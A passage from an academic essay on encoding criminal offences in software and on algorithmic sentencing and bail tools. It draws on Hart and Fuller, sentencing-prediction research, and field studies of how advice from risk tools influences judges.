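The difficulties in coding the provisions are more informative than the percentages. Participants found vague words, sentences that could be parsed in more than one way, lists that weren't meant to be complete, and provisions that overlapped with others in the same Act or elsewhere. A valid program can still handle any of these badly. Witt and colleagues recommend a second process, legal alignment, in which the coders consider the text, context and purpose of each provision as an Australian court would. They think this can resolve many of the difficulties. It cannot resolve in advance what they call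 factual indeterminacy, because whether a quotation is fair, for example, may depend on facts that don't exist until somebody writes the review.

Even if lawyers agree with each other, they may all be wrong, and pairing them with programmers does not seem to prevent mistakes either. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice the mistakes.

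Escher and colleagues blame a difference in training. Computer scientists tend to treat a statute as a closed set of rules from which the answer follows, while lawyers also consider its purpose and how courts use it. The pairs had no good way of combining the two approaches. They were students working on one statute for a short time. Professionals with months to work and a large set of test cases would presumably do better. But Escher and colleagues point out that companies and agencies also build many real tools in a hurry, with people untrained in the other discipline.

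There are real examples of such mistakes, mostly from welfare law. Escher and colleagues mention a benefits system in Colorado that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were beggars, although no legal text used the term. Witt and colleagues discuss Australia's robodebt system, whose designers inadvertently encoded legal errors. The government demanded repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people didn't owe, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Such mistakes would be especially bad in criminal law, where courts have traditionally resolved doubts about the meaning of an offence in the defendant's favour. Teams that consistently made the law too strict would reverse that tradition.

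### No vehicles in the park

Better coders would make fewer mistakes, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to think they would still have to make choices. In a 1958 exchange with Lon Fuller, he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but knowing English isn't enough to decide whether roller skates, a bicycle or a toy car count. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

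Hart thought open texture was unavoidable because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't fully decided what they want. When a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles, someone has to weigh the quiet of the park against the child's enjoyment, a choice the lawmakers may never have considered. The Theft Act's rule about picking wild mushrooms for reward seemed easy to encode, but it leaves a similar choice open. If a neighbour had promised the picker a jar of jam, a court could consider whether that was a reward when the case came up, while a programmer would have to decide beforehand.

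A programmer who encodes the park rule might define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The program would then ban an electric wheelchair from the park and allow a horse-drawn carriage. Its output would be the same for the wheelchair as for a lorry, so the user couldn't tell that the wheelchair was a difficult case.

Fuller objected to Hart by asking whether a ban on vehicles in a park should stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that anyone who voted for the ban wanted to keep out a memorial. Fuller concluded that people can't apply even the clear part of a rule without thinking about what it is for.

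The disagreement matters for encoding because Hart's view suggests a sensible division of labour, in which software handles the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Many park rules could work like that, since a warden can turn away a lorry without considering the purpose of parks. But the programmer has to specify in advance which cases are doubtful, and the truck would be classified as clear. Speeding has cases like this too. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital, where the defence of necessity may excuse him although his speed is not in doubt. They also imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign in the snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning.

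Hart's and Fuller's examples are most damaging to software that consists of fixed rules. A language model doesn't need a definition of "vehicle", and a current one might well argue, if told about the memorial, that the ban was about noise and safety. The question would then stay open until the case arose, so the premise is weaker for language models. It still holds in part because someone chooses the model and writes the prompt, and the South Korean research on acquittals showed that those choices can change the outcome without anybody defining a word differently.

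### Why fault elements are harder

The park rule and the speed limit concern things that a witness can see. Most serious offences also require a fault element, and Robohub reports that Hartzog and Conti doubted whether anyone could automate laws that depend on culpability. They noted that speed is not the same as recklessness. In English criminal law, a person is generally reckless if he knowingly takes a risk that is unreasonable to take in the circumstances as he knows them. A speed sensor would produce identical records for two drivers who pass a school at 45 mph, even if one had noticed the children and the other had missed them while looking for a street sign.

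Dishonesty is even harder to encode because it also depends on the standards of ordinary decent people. Leaving it for a magistrate to decide doesn't change the offence, but then the hard part of the decision isn't automated.

If the programmer instead uses taking without asking as a proxy for dishonesty, the man outside the library is guilty even if he sincerely believed that someone had dumped the bicycle. Nobody has to prove anything about his state of mind, so the programmer has in effect made dishonesty a matter of strict liability. The proxy also acquits a thief who asks a passer-by for permission, knowing that the bicycle isn't hers to give away. Requiring him to ask the owner would fix this, but it would also convict a man who honestly mistook the passer-by for the owner.

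A program can also go out of date while the statute stays the same. If a careful programmer had encoded theft in 2016, the program would have kept applying the old test for dishonesty after *Ivey* until someone rewrote it. Comparing it with the Theft Act would not have revealed the problem.

### Officers and judges interpret too

Defenders of encoding can accept nearly all of this and still question whether it is new. The *Ivey* judges changed the test for dishonesty, and every traffic officer has their own idea of how fast is too fast. Grimmelmann, in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, proposes that we think of programmers as interpreters, like lawyers and judges. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, similarly says that because the machine can't reason about the law by itself, the programmer has to make sure that its behaviour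 captures both the letter and the intent of the law.

This reply is right that interpretation alone is no objection to encoding an offence. A published tolerance of 10 per cent, which a council could debate and change, might even give the public more control over how speeding is enforced than it has when each officer chooses a threshold and tells nobody.

A programmer has to interpret the law before any case arises. An officer who stops a man driving his injured wife to hospital can see her in the back seat, but a programmer has to think of her beforehand. Hartzog made this point when he told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires people to predict different circumstances. A harsh line of code also affects everybody the system covers, rather than just the drivers one harsh officer happens to stop. That is a reason to worry about mistakes in code, but also to expect that fixing them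 will do more good, since a single correction reaches everybody too.

Mistakes are easier to find in code than in an officer's habits, if people can see the code. Seven speed readings were enough to separate four versions of the speeding rule, and officials could run thousands of such tests before adopting a program. Good design also helps. *Programming Languages and Law* describes M++, a language for encoding tax law. Its programs follow the tax code clause by clause, so a lawyer can compare the two. The paper also describes s(LAW), a system that can return several answers depending on how one resolves an ambiguity.

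These advantages don't come automatically with software. Escher and colleagues note that legal software is often proprietary and closed to public inspection. Robohub reports that the law professor Harry Surden, who chaired the discussion of the speeding experiment, gave the example of TurboTax, an American program for preparing tax returns. He said that it contains many judgments about tax law and that the tax authority accepts them more or less without question. Testing is also limited, because people can only test the cases they think of. A team that hadn't thought of a war memorial when it wrote the park rule probably wouldn't think of one when it tested the rule.

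Even open code doesn't always have one obvious meaning. Grimmelmann distinguishes what a program does on a particular computer from what it would do on a computer that worked properly, and from what it would do if it had no bugs. Suppose a program that issues speeding tickets is meant to treat an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence but, because of a bug, issues a second ticket whenever the stretch continues past midnight. The driver owes two fines if the law adopts the program's output, but only one if it adopts what the programmer was trying to write. A court would have to choose between the letter and the intent of the code, much as it does with a statute.

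### Who has the control afterwards

The experiments are better evidence that control over the definition of offences passes to other people than that it disappears. The West Point students had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or several hundred, so humans still made the decision, but nobody had given them the authority to make it. Robohub reports that the results count against outsourcing the encoding of law to third parties, since details that look minor may need a decision from someone with rule-making authority. In the tachograph rules, a lawmaker made such a decision itself, though not very well.

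This evidence supports the critics' premise in a limited form. Encoding an offence in fixed rules tends to settle questions that the legal text left open, even for speeding, and the person who settles them may be an unelected contractor. How often this happens in criminal justice is unknown, because the evidence comes from students, three research assistants and some serious failures in welfare systems. Nothing in the evidence suggests that this transfer of decisions is permanent. Parliament could take the decisions back by legislating, provided it is told that programmers have made them.

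Control over individual cases, by contrast, may not pass to anyone. If a ticket issued by a program is final, the officer can no longer decide whether to excuse the man driving to hospital, and the programmer, who has never heard of him, doesn't decide either. Whether this control is lost depends on how officials use the software. A magistrate loses none if the program leaves the question of dishonesty for the magistrate to answer. To keep control of an encoded speeding offence, a legislature would need to define what counts as one offence, set the tolerance, and name an official who can cancel a ticket.

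## Whether past sentences become the standard for new ones

The second premise of the slippery slope argument is that the past sentences in a program's database become a standard for new ones, so that a judge who departs from them feels she has to explain herself. Nobody wrote this standard, because each judge whose sentence went into the database was dealing with one offender. When a program applies a written rule instead, people who dislike the rule can ask its author to change it.

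### How past cases become a figure

A sentence recommendation system has to find past cases that resemble the new one and turn them into a number of months. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Chinese criminal cases. A small language model takes a description of the facts and lists the factors that affect the sentence, such as the sum involved or a confession. When it needs more legal information, it writes a query and picks a source to search: 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 legal books, 200 local sentencing guidelines or 10.7 million criminal judgments. The search returns the three closest matches, and the model continues its analysis with them until it arrives at a prison term.

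The search for similar judgments gives a high score to those that share many words with the query, especially words that are rare elsewhere. This works well for offence names, amounts of money and stock legal phrases. But a judge looking for a similar case wants one that is equally serious, and the reports of two equally serious thefts may have few words in common.

Similar cases can also mislead if the rule that separates them is written elsewhere. Chen and colleagues give the example of a man in Hunan province who obtained 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. He confessed, repaid the money and won the victim's forgiveness. In China, fraud involving a "large" amount carries up to three years in prison, and a "huge" amount three to ten years. Hunan's guideline treats 50,000 yuan as huge. The new system found the guideline, started in the higher range and reduced the sentence to the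 three-year minimum because of the confession and the forgiveness. The judge had given the same sentence. An older system, which relied mainly on statutes and past cases, missed the guideline and suggested one to two years.

Somebody also has to decide which features of a case count. Hildebrandt (2020) points out in *Code-Driven Law* that when legal norms are mined from past judgments, the power to interpret the law passes to whoever designs the list of features, and some of it to the students or paralegals who label the cases. If the list has no entry for homelessness, the system will match a homeless man who stole a coat to keep warm with the same past cases as someone who stole one to sell.

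Chen and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model produces many answers and a score makes the better ones more likely in future. The score was

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P.

O is 1 if the model's sentence falls in the same band as the real one, and 0 otherwise. P is a rating between 0 and 1 that another language model gives to the list of factors. A model scores 0.2 if it lists the factors perfectly but picks the wrong band, and 0.8 if it picks the right band but its list is rated 0. Because the right band is whichever one the real judge chose, past sentences are by definition the standard during training. If that judge was too harsh, the model scores well by being just as harsh.

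The system picked the right one of ten sentence-length bands in 46.2% of about 8,200 cases in the main test set, and in 44.3% of 1,698 cases in a second set. A much simpler program that only weighs the words in the facts got 42.1% and 33.2%. These figures don't show how far off the wrong answers were. If the real sentence was ten months, a prediction of eleven months counts as right, while predictions of thirteen months and eight years count as equally wrong. The system was also weaker on the less common bands, and its success rate on the main test set falls to 31.7% if every band counts equally. The researchers had already removed cases with several charges, and cases that ended in death, life imprisonment or no prison term, from the main dataset.

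A larger model would probably do better, but even a perfect one couldn't reach 100% accuracy. If five judges would give the same offender five different sentences, any single prediction can match at most one of them. Some of the 54% failure rate must therefore come from disagreement between judges, which is what such systems are supposed to reduce. Three of the experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted also disagreed when they rated 200 of the model's lists of factors. The correlation between their ratings was only about 0.64.

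### Chiao's case for predicting what judges would do

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao makes the main argument for such systems in *Predicting Proportionality* (2018). Proportionality is the principle that a punishment should be as severe as the offence is serious. Judges often have to rely on their own sense of what is fitting, and they differ. Ryberg's *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases.

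Chiao wants software to predict what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate. As Ryberg sets out the proposal, the judge enters the relevant facts and receives a prediction based on her own and her colleagues' earlier sentences. She may ignore it, and Chiao thinks she should in highly unusual cases. She has to give reasons for her sentence, so that sentencing doesn't turn into "an exercise in rubberstamping". The court then adds her sentence to the data for future predictions.

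One attraction of predicting sentences from past cases is that people don't have to agree on what punishment is for. A judge who believes in deterrence and one who believes in desert can both learn from the prediction. The method also suits people who think that moral judgment depends on the details of a case and that no general formula can capture it, because the software imitates judgments without a stated principle. Judges often don't know what sentences their colleagues have been giving, and it is hard to object to telling them.

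However, Chiao's proposal only works if the second premise is at least partly true. Disparity can't fall unless judges move toward the prediction, so past sentences must influence new ones. How far judges follow such advice is a question for experiments on deference, but a defender who promises more consistent sentences can't deny that the database will affect them. The disagreement is about whether this influence is bad.

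### Five judges and their average

Suppose five judges would give the same burglar 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. A system shows them the average, 24 months, and each judge moves halfway toward it:

new sentence = own view + ½ × (average − own view).

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Average | Gap between A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 24 | 24 |
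| With the system | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

The spread halves, but the average stays the same because the increases and decreases cancel out. Judge C happened to favour 24 months for this burglar. That became the standard for burglars like him because it was in the middle, though nobody has judged that it should be the standard.

Later sentences depend on whether the judges change their minds. If Judge A still believes in 12 months and moves halfway each time, she will keep giving 18 months and the gap will stay at 12 months. If she now believes in 18, she will move to 21 next time. If the others do the same, the gap will shrink to 6 months and then to 3. A newly appointed judge who has learned the job from the database might start at 24.

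The five new sentences, all close to 24 months, go back into the data, as Chiao proposes. The old average helped to produce them, so they aren't independent opinions, although they look that way. Someone who saw only the later data would think that judges had never disagreed much about this kind of burglary.

The software would also seem to improve. A prediction of 24 months is off by 7.2 months on average before the judges see it, and by 3.6 months after they have moved halfway toward it. Hildebrandt discusses how predictions affect the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Economists call this the Goodhart effect, and it usually makes a measure less reliable. Here it would make the prediction more reliable without making it a better guide to the right sentence, so a justice ministry shouldn't treat rising accuracy after a system's introduction as proof that the system works.

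The average can move if the pressure comes from one side. Suppose newspapers criticise only lenient sentences, so judges below the average move halfway up to it and judges above it don't move at all. The five sentences become 18, 21, 24, 30 and 36, and the average rises to 25.8. If the system always shows the latest average and the judges' own views don't change, it eventually settles at about 26.6 months. Burglars would get longer sentences on average, even though no legislature had voted for the increase and no judge had come to favour harsher sentences.

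### Ryberg's objection

Ryberg, a philosopher at Roskilde University in Denmark, assumes for the sake of argument that the software makes sentences more uniform, and asks whether this is an improvement. Proportionality has a relative part, which requires equally serious crimes to receive equally severe punishments. But a country could meet that requirement while giving 25 years for minor theft, as long as it punished worse crimes even more. Proportionality therefore also needs an absolute part, which concerns how much punishment a given crime deserves.

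The table gives the average distance between the five judges' sentences and the deserved sentence, for each of three views of what the burglar deserves.

| Deserved sentence | Average error without the system | Average error with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 18 months | 8.4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If the burglar deserves 12 months, Judge A was exactly right before she saw the average. The system moves her and Judge B away from the right sentence by as much as it moves Judges D and E closer to it, so it achieves nothing by this measure.

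Ryberg thinks something like the last row is realistic. Most modern retributivists, who believe punishment should depend on what offenders deserve, think courts punish many crimes much too severely. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential, held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. On this view, Chiao's system would cluster sentences more tightly around a level that is too high.

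A defender can reply that equal treatment is valuable in itself. If two men commit the same burglary and one spends three times as long in prison, he has a complaint even if both sentences are too long. Ryberg responds that nobody has explained how to weigh this kind of fairness against desert. If equality always came first, a second petty thief would have to get 20 years because the first one did. But always putting desert first would justify any amount of disparity between judges if it moved the average sentence even slightly closer to the deserved one.

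Weighing equality against desert is a real difficulty for the theory, but it matters little in the example. When the burglar deserves 12 months, the system leaves the average error unchanged and makes the sentences more equal, so anyone who gives equality any positive weight should prefer the system. The weighing problem only arises when a change makes sentences more equal but less deserved, or the reverse.

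Another reply is that disparity makes people lose confidence in the courts. Ryberg doubts that this always holds, because the public may not notice disparity without an obvious pattern. Defence lawyers do seem to notice it. In Scotland, judges called sheriffs hear most criminal cases. Tata's *Sentencing and penal decision-making* describes "sheriff shopping", in which cases are adjourned unnecessarily because some sheriffs seem harsher than others.

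Ryberg also mentions, but quickly puts aside, the reply that each extra month of undeserved prison might be worse than the one before. One man serving 24 months too many would then be worse than two men each serving 12 too many. Ryberg knows of nobody who has defended this, but Thomsen says that many theories of just sentencing treat large errors as disproportionately bad, especially errors toward harshness.

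The value of consistency depends on who is right. Suppose the harm of a wrong sentence grows with the square of the error, and the burglar deserves 12 months. The average harm is then 216 without the system and 162 with it, so greater consistency removes a quarter of it. But if the five judges disagreed as much as before and lowered their average to 12 months, the harm would fall to 72. Consistency therefore reduces harm even around the wrong average, but correcting the average reduces it more. A system that learns only from past sentences can't make that correction, because nothing in its data shows that the average is wrong.

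### Writing the standard by hand

Thomsen would keep past sentences out of the software. He argues that machine learning suits problems like predicting rain, where anyone can check whether it rained on a past day, but nobody can check in the same way whether a past sentence was just. If courts have generally punished too much, a model trained on their decisions would at best reproduce the same injustice more efficiently and consistently.

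He proposes that people write the model by hand from a theory of just sentencing. Since philosophers disagree about which theory is true, the model can combine several of them. In his example, we give three theories probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days.

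Thomsen admits that this is too simple, partly because the theories don't treat errors in both directions as equally bad. But his method makes the standard explicit. Someone who thinks the first theory deserves more than 45% can argue for a higher number and work out how much shorter the sentence would then be. An average of ten million judgments is much harder to dispute.

Ryberg considers a related idea, a database of the sentences that offenders ought to have received, and finds that it leads to a dilemma. A system built on real sentences is practical but may spread a bad standard. Judges would have to do an enormous amount of work to create one built on ideal sentences, and society wouldn't accept its recommendations if they were far from what the legislature had decided. Thomsen's hand-written model would avoid most of that work but would face the same resistance.

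Thomsen is more worried that politicians would gain control of the model. Many of them win votes by promising harsher sentences, and judges currently use their discretion to soften the effect. They could no longer do this under his proposal, because the software would ordinarily determine the sentence. He concludes that although automated sentencing is desirable in theory, it may be better not to try it. His worry complicates the objection that automation erodes human control, because a model written by elected politicians would increase their control over the general level of punishment while reducing judges' control over individual cases.

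Hand-written rules also become outdated. Hildebrandt's complaint that code "scales the past" and "freezes the future" is about rules written in code, so it applies more directly to Thomsen's model than to Chiao's. Like a program that encodes the ban on vehicles in the park, a hand-written sentencing model can only cover situations its author foresaw. Predictions from past cases are easier to update, since a court can keep adding new cases. But Hildebrandt notes that nobody can train an algorithm on future data, and machine learning relies on the assumption that future cases will be distributed like past ones. If judges come to regard domestic violence as more serious than their predecessors did, the old sentences will keep new ones lower for as long as they remain in the data.

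### Judges already follow past sentences

The obvious defence of Chiao's system is that judges have always followed each other's sentences. They ask colleagues about the usual sentence, lawyers cite earlier cases, and appeal courts correct sentences that are far from the norm. An objection to standards that nobody chose would therefore also apply to much of ordinary sentencing.

Scotland had a clear example of this without any software. In 1987 its criminal appeal court held that it was wrong to make an accused person realise that an early guilty plea would get him a lower sentence. Judges could still reduce a sentence for an early plea, but only according to the facts of each case. In *Du Plooy* (2003) the court kept the reduction optional, up to about a third, and asked judges to state openly whether they had given one and how large it was. According to Tata, some practitioners now seem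 to believe that judges must give this optional discount for every early plea. The practice hasn't become uniform, though, because some judges apparently have private policies of refusing it for certain offences.

*DPP v Dalgliesh* (2017) was an incest case from the Australian state of Victoria. The state's Court of Appeal thought that sentences for such offences were too low, but let the offender's sentence stand because it was in line with current practice. The High Court of Australia reversed this decision, holding that current practice was only one of the things a court had to consider and couldn't control the outcome. The case supports the critics, since experienced judges felt unable to depart from a standard they thought was wrong, but it also supports the defenders, since a higher court corrected the mistake through an ordinary appeal.

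Precedent has an advantage over an average of past sentences because an earlier judgment comes with reasons, and a judge can say why they don't apply to the burglar in front of her. An average of 200 judgments has no reasons for her to answer and no author who could defend or amend it, whereas a commission can defend or amend the American sentencing guidelines.

Legislatures can reset a sentencing standard that has gone wrong, whether it came from judges or from a database. Parliament did this when it created a presumption that courts in England and Wales would suspend short prison sentences. But if courts use a database, someone has to reset the database too. Suppose a system averages the latest 200 burglary cases, 20 new ones arrive every year, and a new law lowers the usual sentence from 24 months to 12. Even if every judge obeys the law at once, the average will be 22.8 months after one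 year and 18 after five, and it will take ten years to reach 12. The delay will be longer if the old average influences the new sentences.

The simple remedy is to delete the cases from before the reform. For a while the system would have too few cases to recommend anything, so judges would have to form their own views of the new law. That would inconvenience a court that wanted consistency, but it would also restore the independent opinions that the feedback had removed.

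### Four systems in use

In the 1990s, researchers at Strathclyde University developed a sentencing information system for Scotland's High Court. It was meant to show judges the pattern of past sentences for similar offences and offenders while leaving the choice of sentence to them. The Lawyer's *Scots judges back sentencing system* reports that High Court judges welcomed it. They had traditionally been wary of anything that looked like a sentencing policy. Tata explains that senior judges thought a policy would threaten their independence and the principle that every case is unique, and a system that only displayed past sentences didn't require them to have a policy.

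The system never became a permanent part of Scottish sentencing. In *Resolute ambivalence* (2000), Cyrus Tata, who had worked on the system, examined why judiciaries don't adopt such systems permanently. In *Sentencing councils need high quality data*, he reports that Scotland's official data can't provide meaningful insights into sentencing practice, partly because they represent cases with several convictions poorly. *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland*, a report for the Scottish Sentencing Council by Tata, Gormley and colleagues (2026), calls for new and more detailed data sources. According to material from the Scottish Government, no single body has the authority to set standards for justice data.

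Scotland is a counterexample to the idea that a first step inevitably leads to the next, because past sentences can't become the standard if judges can't look them up. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a database works well, since Scotland's judges didn't depend on their system and so could let it lapse.

Judges and lawyers in New South Wales still use a computerised sentencing database that the state's Judicial Commission has run since around 1990. A user selects an offence and features such as the plea and any previous convictions, and sees how many offenders received each type and length of sentence. Lawyers regularly cite these statistics in appeals, which suggests they expect the figures to carry some weight.

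Australian courts have limited that weight. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), a tax fraud case from New South Wales, the High Court held that past sentences show the range that courts have imposed, but not that the range is correct. This rule matches Ryberg's point. A judge may still be influenced by a graph on her screen, but the rule lets a prosecutor who wants a longer sentence, or a defendant who wants a shorter one, argue that the whole pattern is wrong, and the judge has to consider that argument.

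Chinese courts use past cases more actively. Chen and colleagues report that judges there already have software that predicts the charge and the relevant law as an aid. Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has told judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when no clear rule applies. Some courts have also introduced deviation warnings, which alert the judge, or sometimes a supervisor, when a proposed sentence is unusually high or low compared with earlier ones. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court declared that artificial intelligence must never replace a judge's decision and that its results are only for reference.

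A warning puts more pressure on judges than a graph does, because a judge who departs from the usual sentence may have to explain this to a superior. The effect also depends on the threshold for a warning. Suppose the system warns any of the five judges whose sentence is more than one standard deviation from the average. The standard deviation is about 8.5 months at first, so Judges A and E receive warnings and move just inside the limit. This reduces the standard deviation to 6.6 months, and the system warns them again. After they move a second time, it falls to 5.6 months. Judges B and D, who are 6 months from the average and have never changed their sentences, are now outside the limit too.

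If the process continued, all five judges would end up close to 24 months without any of them ever receiving an order. With a fixed limit of, say, 10 months, it would have stopped after affecting only Judges A and E. This hypothetical example doesn't describe any Chinese system, but it shows that a technical setting can determine how much judges continue to disagree. The people who choose that setting, although they sentence nobody themselves, influence how far a judge can depart from the usual sentence without trouble.

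Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak piloted software that recommended sentences. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports that Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, developed it. The company said it had held consultations and taken steps to address some of the concerns raised. Authorities generally defend such systems by saying they make sentencing more consistent and clear backlogs quickly and cheaply.

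A recommended sentence conveys less than the graphs in New South Wales. If a magistrate sees that earlier sentences for the same offence ranged from 12 to 36 months, she knows that her colleagues disagreed and that she has to choose. If she sees only "24 months", the disagreement is hidden, and a sentence of 12 months looks like an exception even though a colleague might have given it routinely. A system could easily show both the recommendation and the range, so this is more an argument for better design than against using past cases.

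A defence lawyer named Ismail, whose client faced a minor drug possession charge, complained to BusinessLIVE that the AI's recommended sentence was too harsh. He also objected that Malaysia's criminal procedure code didn't provide for the use of AI in the courts, and he thought its use was unconstitutional. This second objection would have applied even to a lenient recommendation. Australian law defines what past sentences can and can't prove, so lawyers there know how to argue against them. Without such a rule, Ismail could dispute the recommended sentence but had no settled way to show how much weight it should have had.

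## Whether a judge who receives advice still decides

The Malaysian software only recommended sentences, so a magistrate could reject them. The third premise of the slippery slope argument is that judges rarely use this freedom and in time approve whatever the software suggests.

Agreement between judges and a program doesn't prove that the judges follow its advice. If a magistrate and a program both favour a £400 fine for a man who took a bicycle, she might have chosen that fine without the program. Advice affects a decision only if the judge would have decided differently without it, so researchers have to compare cases in which judges saw the advice with similar cases in which they didn't.

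### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an available starting number, even if it is worthless as evidence. Any number can be an anchor, including a prosecutor's demand. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much and neglect other information. An automated recommendation of 24 months could influence a judge in both ways.

In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested anchoring by asking German legal professionals to sentence a fictional shoplifter. Each participant first rolled a pair of dice and wrote down the total as the prosecutor's demand, in months. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 chose an average of about 5.3 months on probation, and those who rolled a 9 chose about 7.8.

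A difference of 6 months in the roll produced a difference of about 2.5 months in the sentence. That is a pull of roughly 0.42, close to the one half in the example of the five judges and the burglar. The effect is surprisingly strong, because the participants had rolled the dice themselves and had good reason to think the number meant nothing. But there were only 52 participants, the shoplifting case was invented, and nobody argued for a different sentence.

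Court officials sometimes miscalculate the sentence that a guideline recommends. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied such mistakes in 2012 and found that recommendations that were too high or too low changed the sentences judges imposed (reported in Albright, 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). These errors contain no information about the offender, so they would not have affected a judge who had worked out the sentence independently. However, a judge who doesn't know about the error has good reason to take the guideline seriously. The study therefore shows that recommendations influence sentences, but not that judges have stopped thinking about them.

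### A randomised trial at bail hearings

Most field research on software that advises judges concerns scores for the risk that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research, most of it American, and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often override the advice, and saw no sign of over-reliance. Even in a laboratory study without judges, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were about a third lower where courts used such tools, but it rated this evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

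The strongest study is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to demand cash bail, which the person must pay to leave jail, or accept a signature bond, a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

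According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee assigned case numbers in sequence, and the number determined whether the judge received the assessment, so the selection was effectively random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the lawyers told her about the person's job and family. She could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

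*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim figures for 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it, so the following rates can be worked out.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
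| Judge demanded cash bail against a recommendation for a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge accepted a signature bond against a recommendation for cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Without seeing it, judges would have gone against the recommendation in about 30% of decisions, so the advice removed roughly a fifth of that disagreement. Judges were still far from deferring to the formula, since those who saw it recommend cash bail rejected that recommendation almost half the time.

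The judges' 75.5% rate of agreement with the tool greatly overstates its influence, because most of those decisions would have been the same without it. It is easy to confuse agreement with influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say judges followed the recommendations they saw 70% of the time, but in the interim figures that is the agreement rate for judges who hadn't seen them.

They also describe the trial's result as null, which is true of the quality of the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve judges' ability to tell who would miss court or commit a crime. The formula alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary. Judges would probably have made more mistakes if they had followed it more often. But premise 3 concerns influence, and the advice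 did have a small influence on the judges. The share of people who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, so the advice mostly affected which people had to pay.

One trial in one county can't settle the matter. The same court handled cases with and without the tool, so judges may have applied what they learned from the scores to cases where they had none. That would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on this trial to examine how the design of such experiments can change the measured effect.

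### Kentucky's judges and their old habits

Kentucky offers the best evidence on whether deference takes years to develop, as critics of sentencing software might argue. A law that took effect there in June 2011 made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose too. The changes then faded as judges returned to their previous habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, and that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

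Albright studied the same reform over a shorter period and separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges were already told whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law left the score unchanged but added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. If judges used the software only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions, because it added no information about the defendant.

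The recommendation against money bail made a large difference. Albright compared about 131,000 decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. The recommendation increased the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to post money by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. The relative increase was similar among moderate-risk defendants whose scores were just below the cut-off. Judges still often demanded money despite the recommendation. Only 32% of all defendants had avoided money bail before the reform, while the recommendation covered 90% of them.

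Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge from blame. Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant will commit a crime or miss court with probability p if released without money bail, and expects to suffer blame c if that happens. Demanding money has its own expected cost, D, because some people who can't pay stay in jail. She releases the defendant without money bail if

p × c < D.

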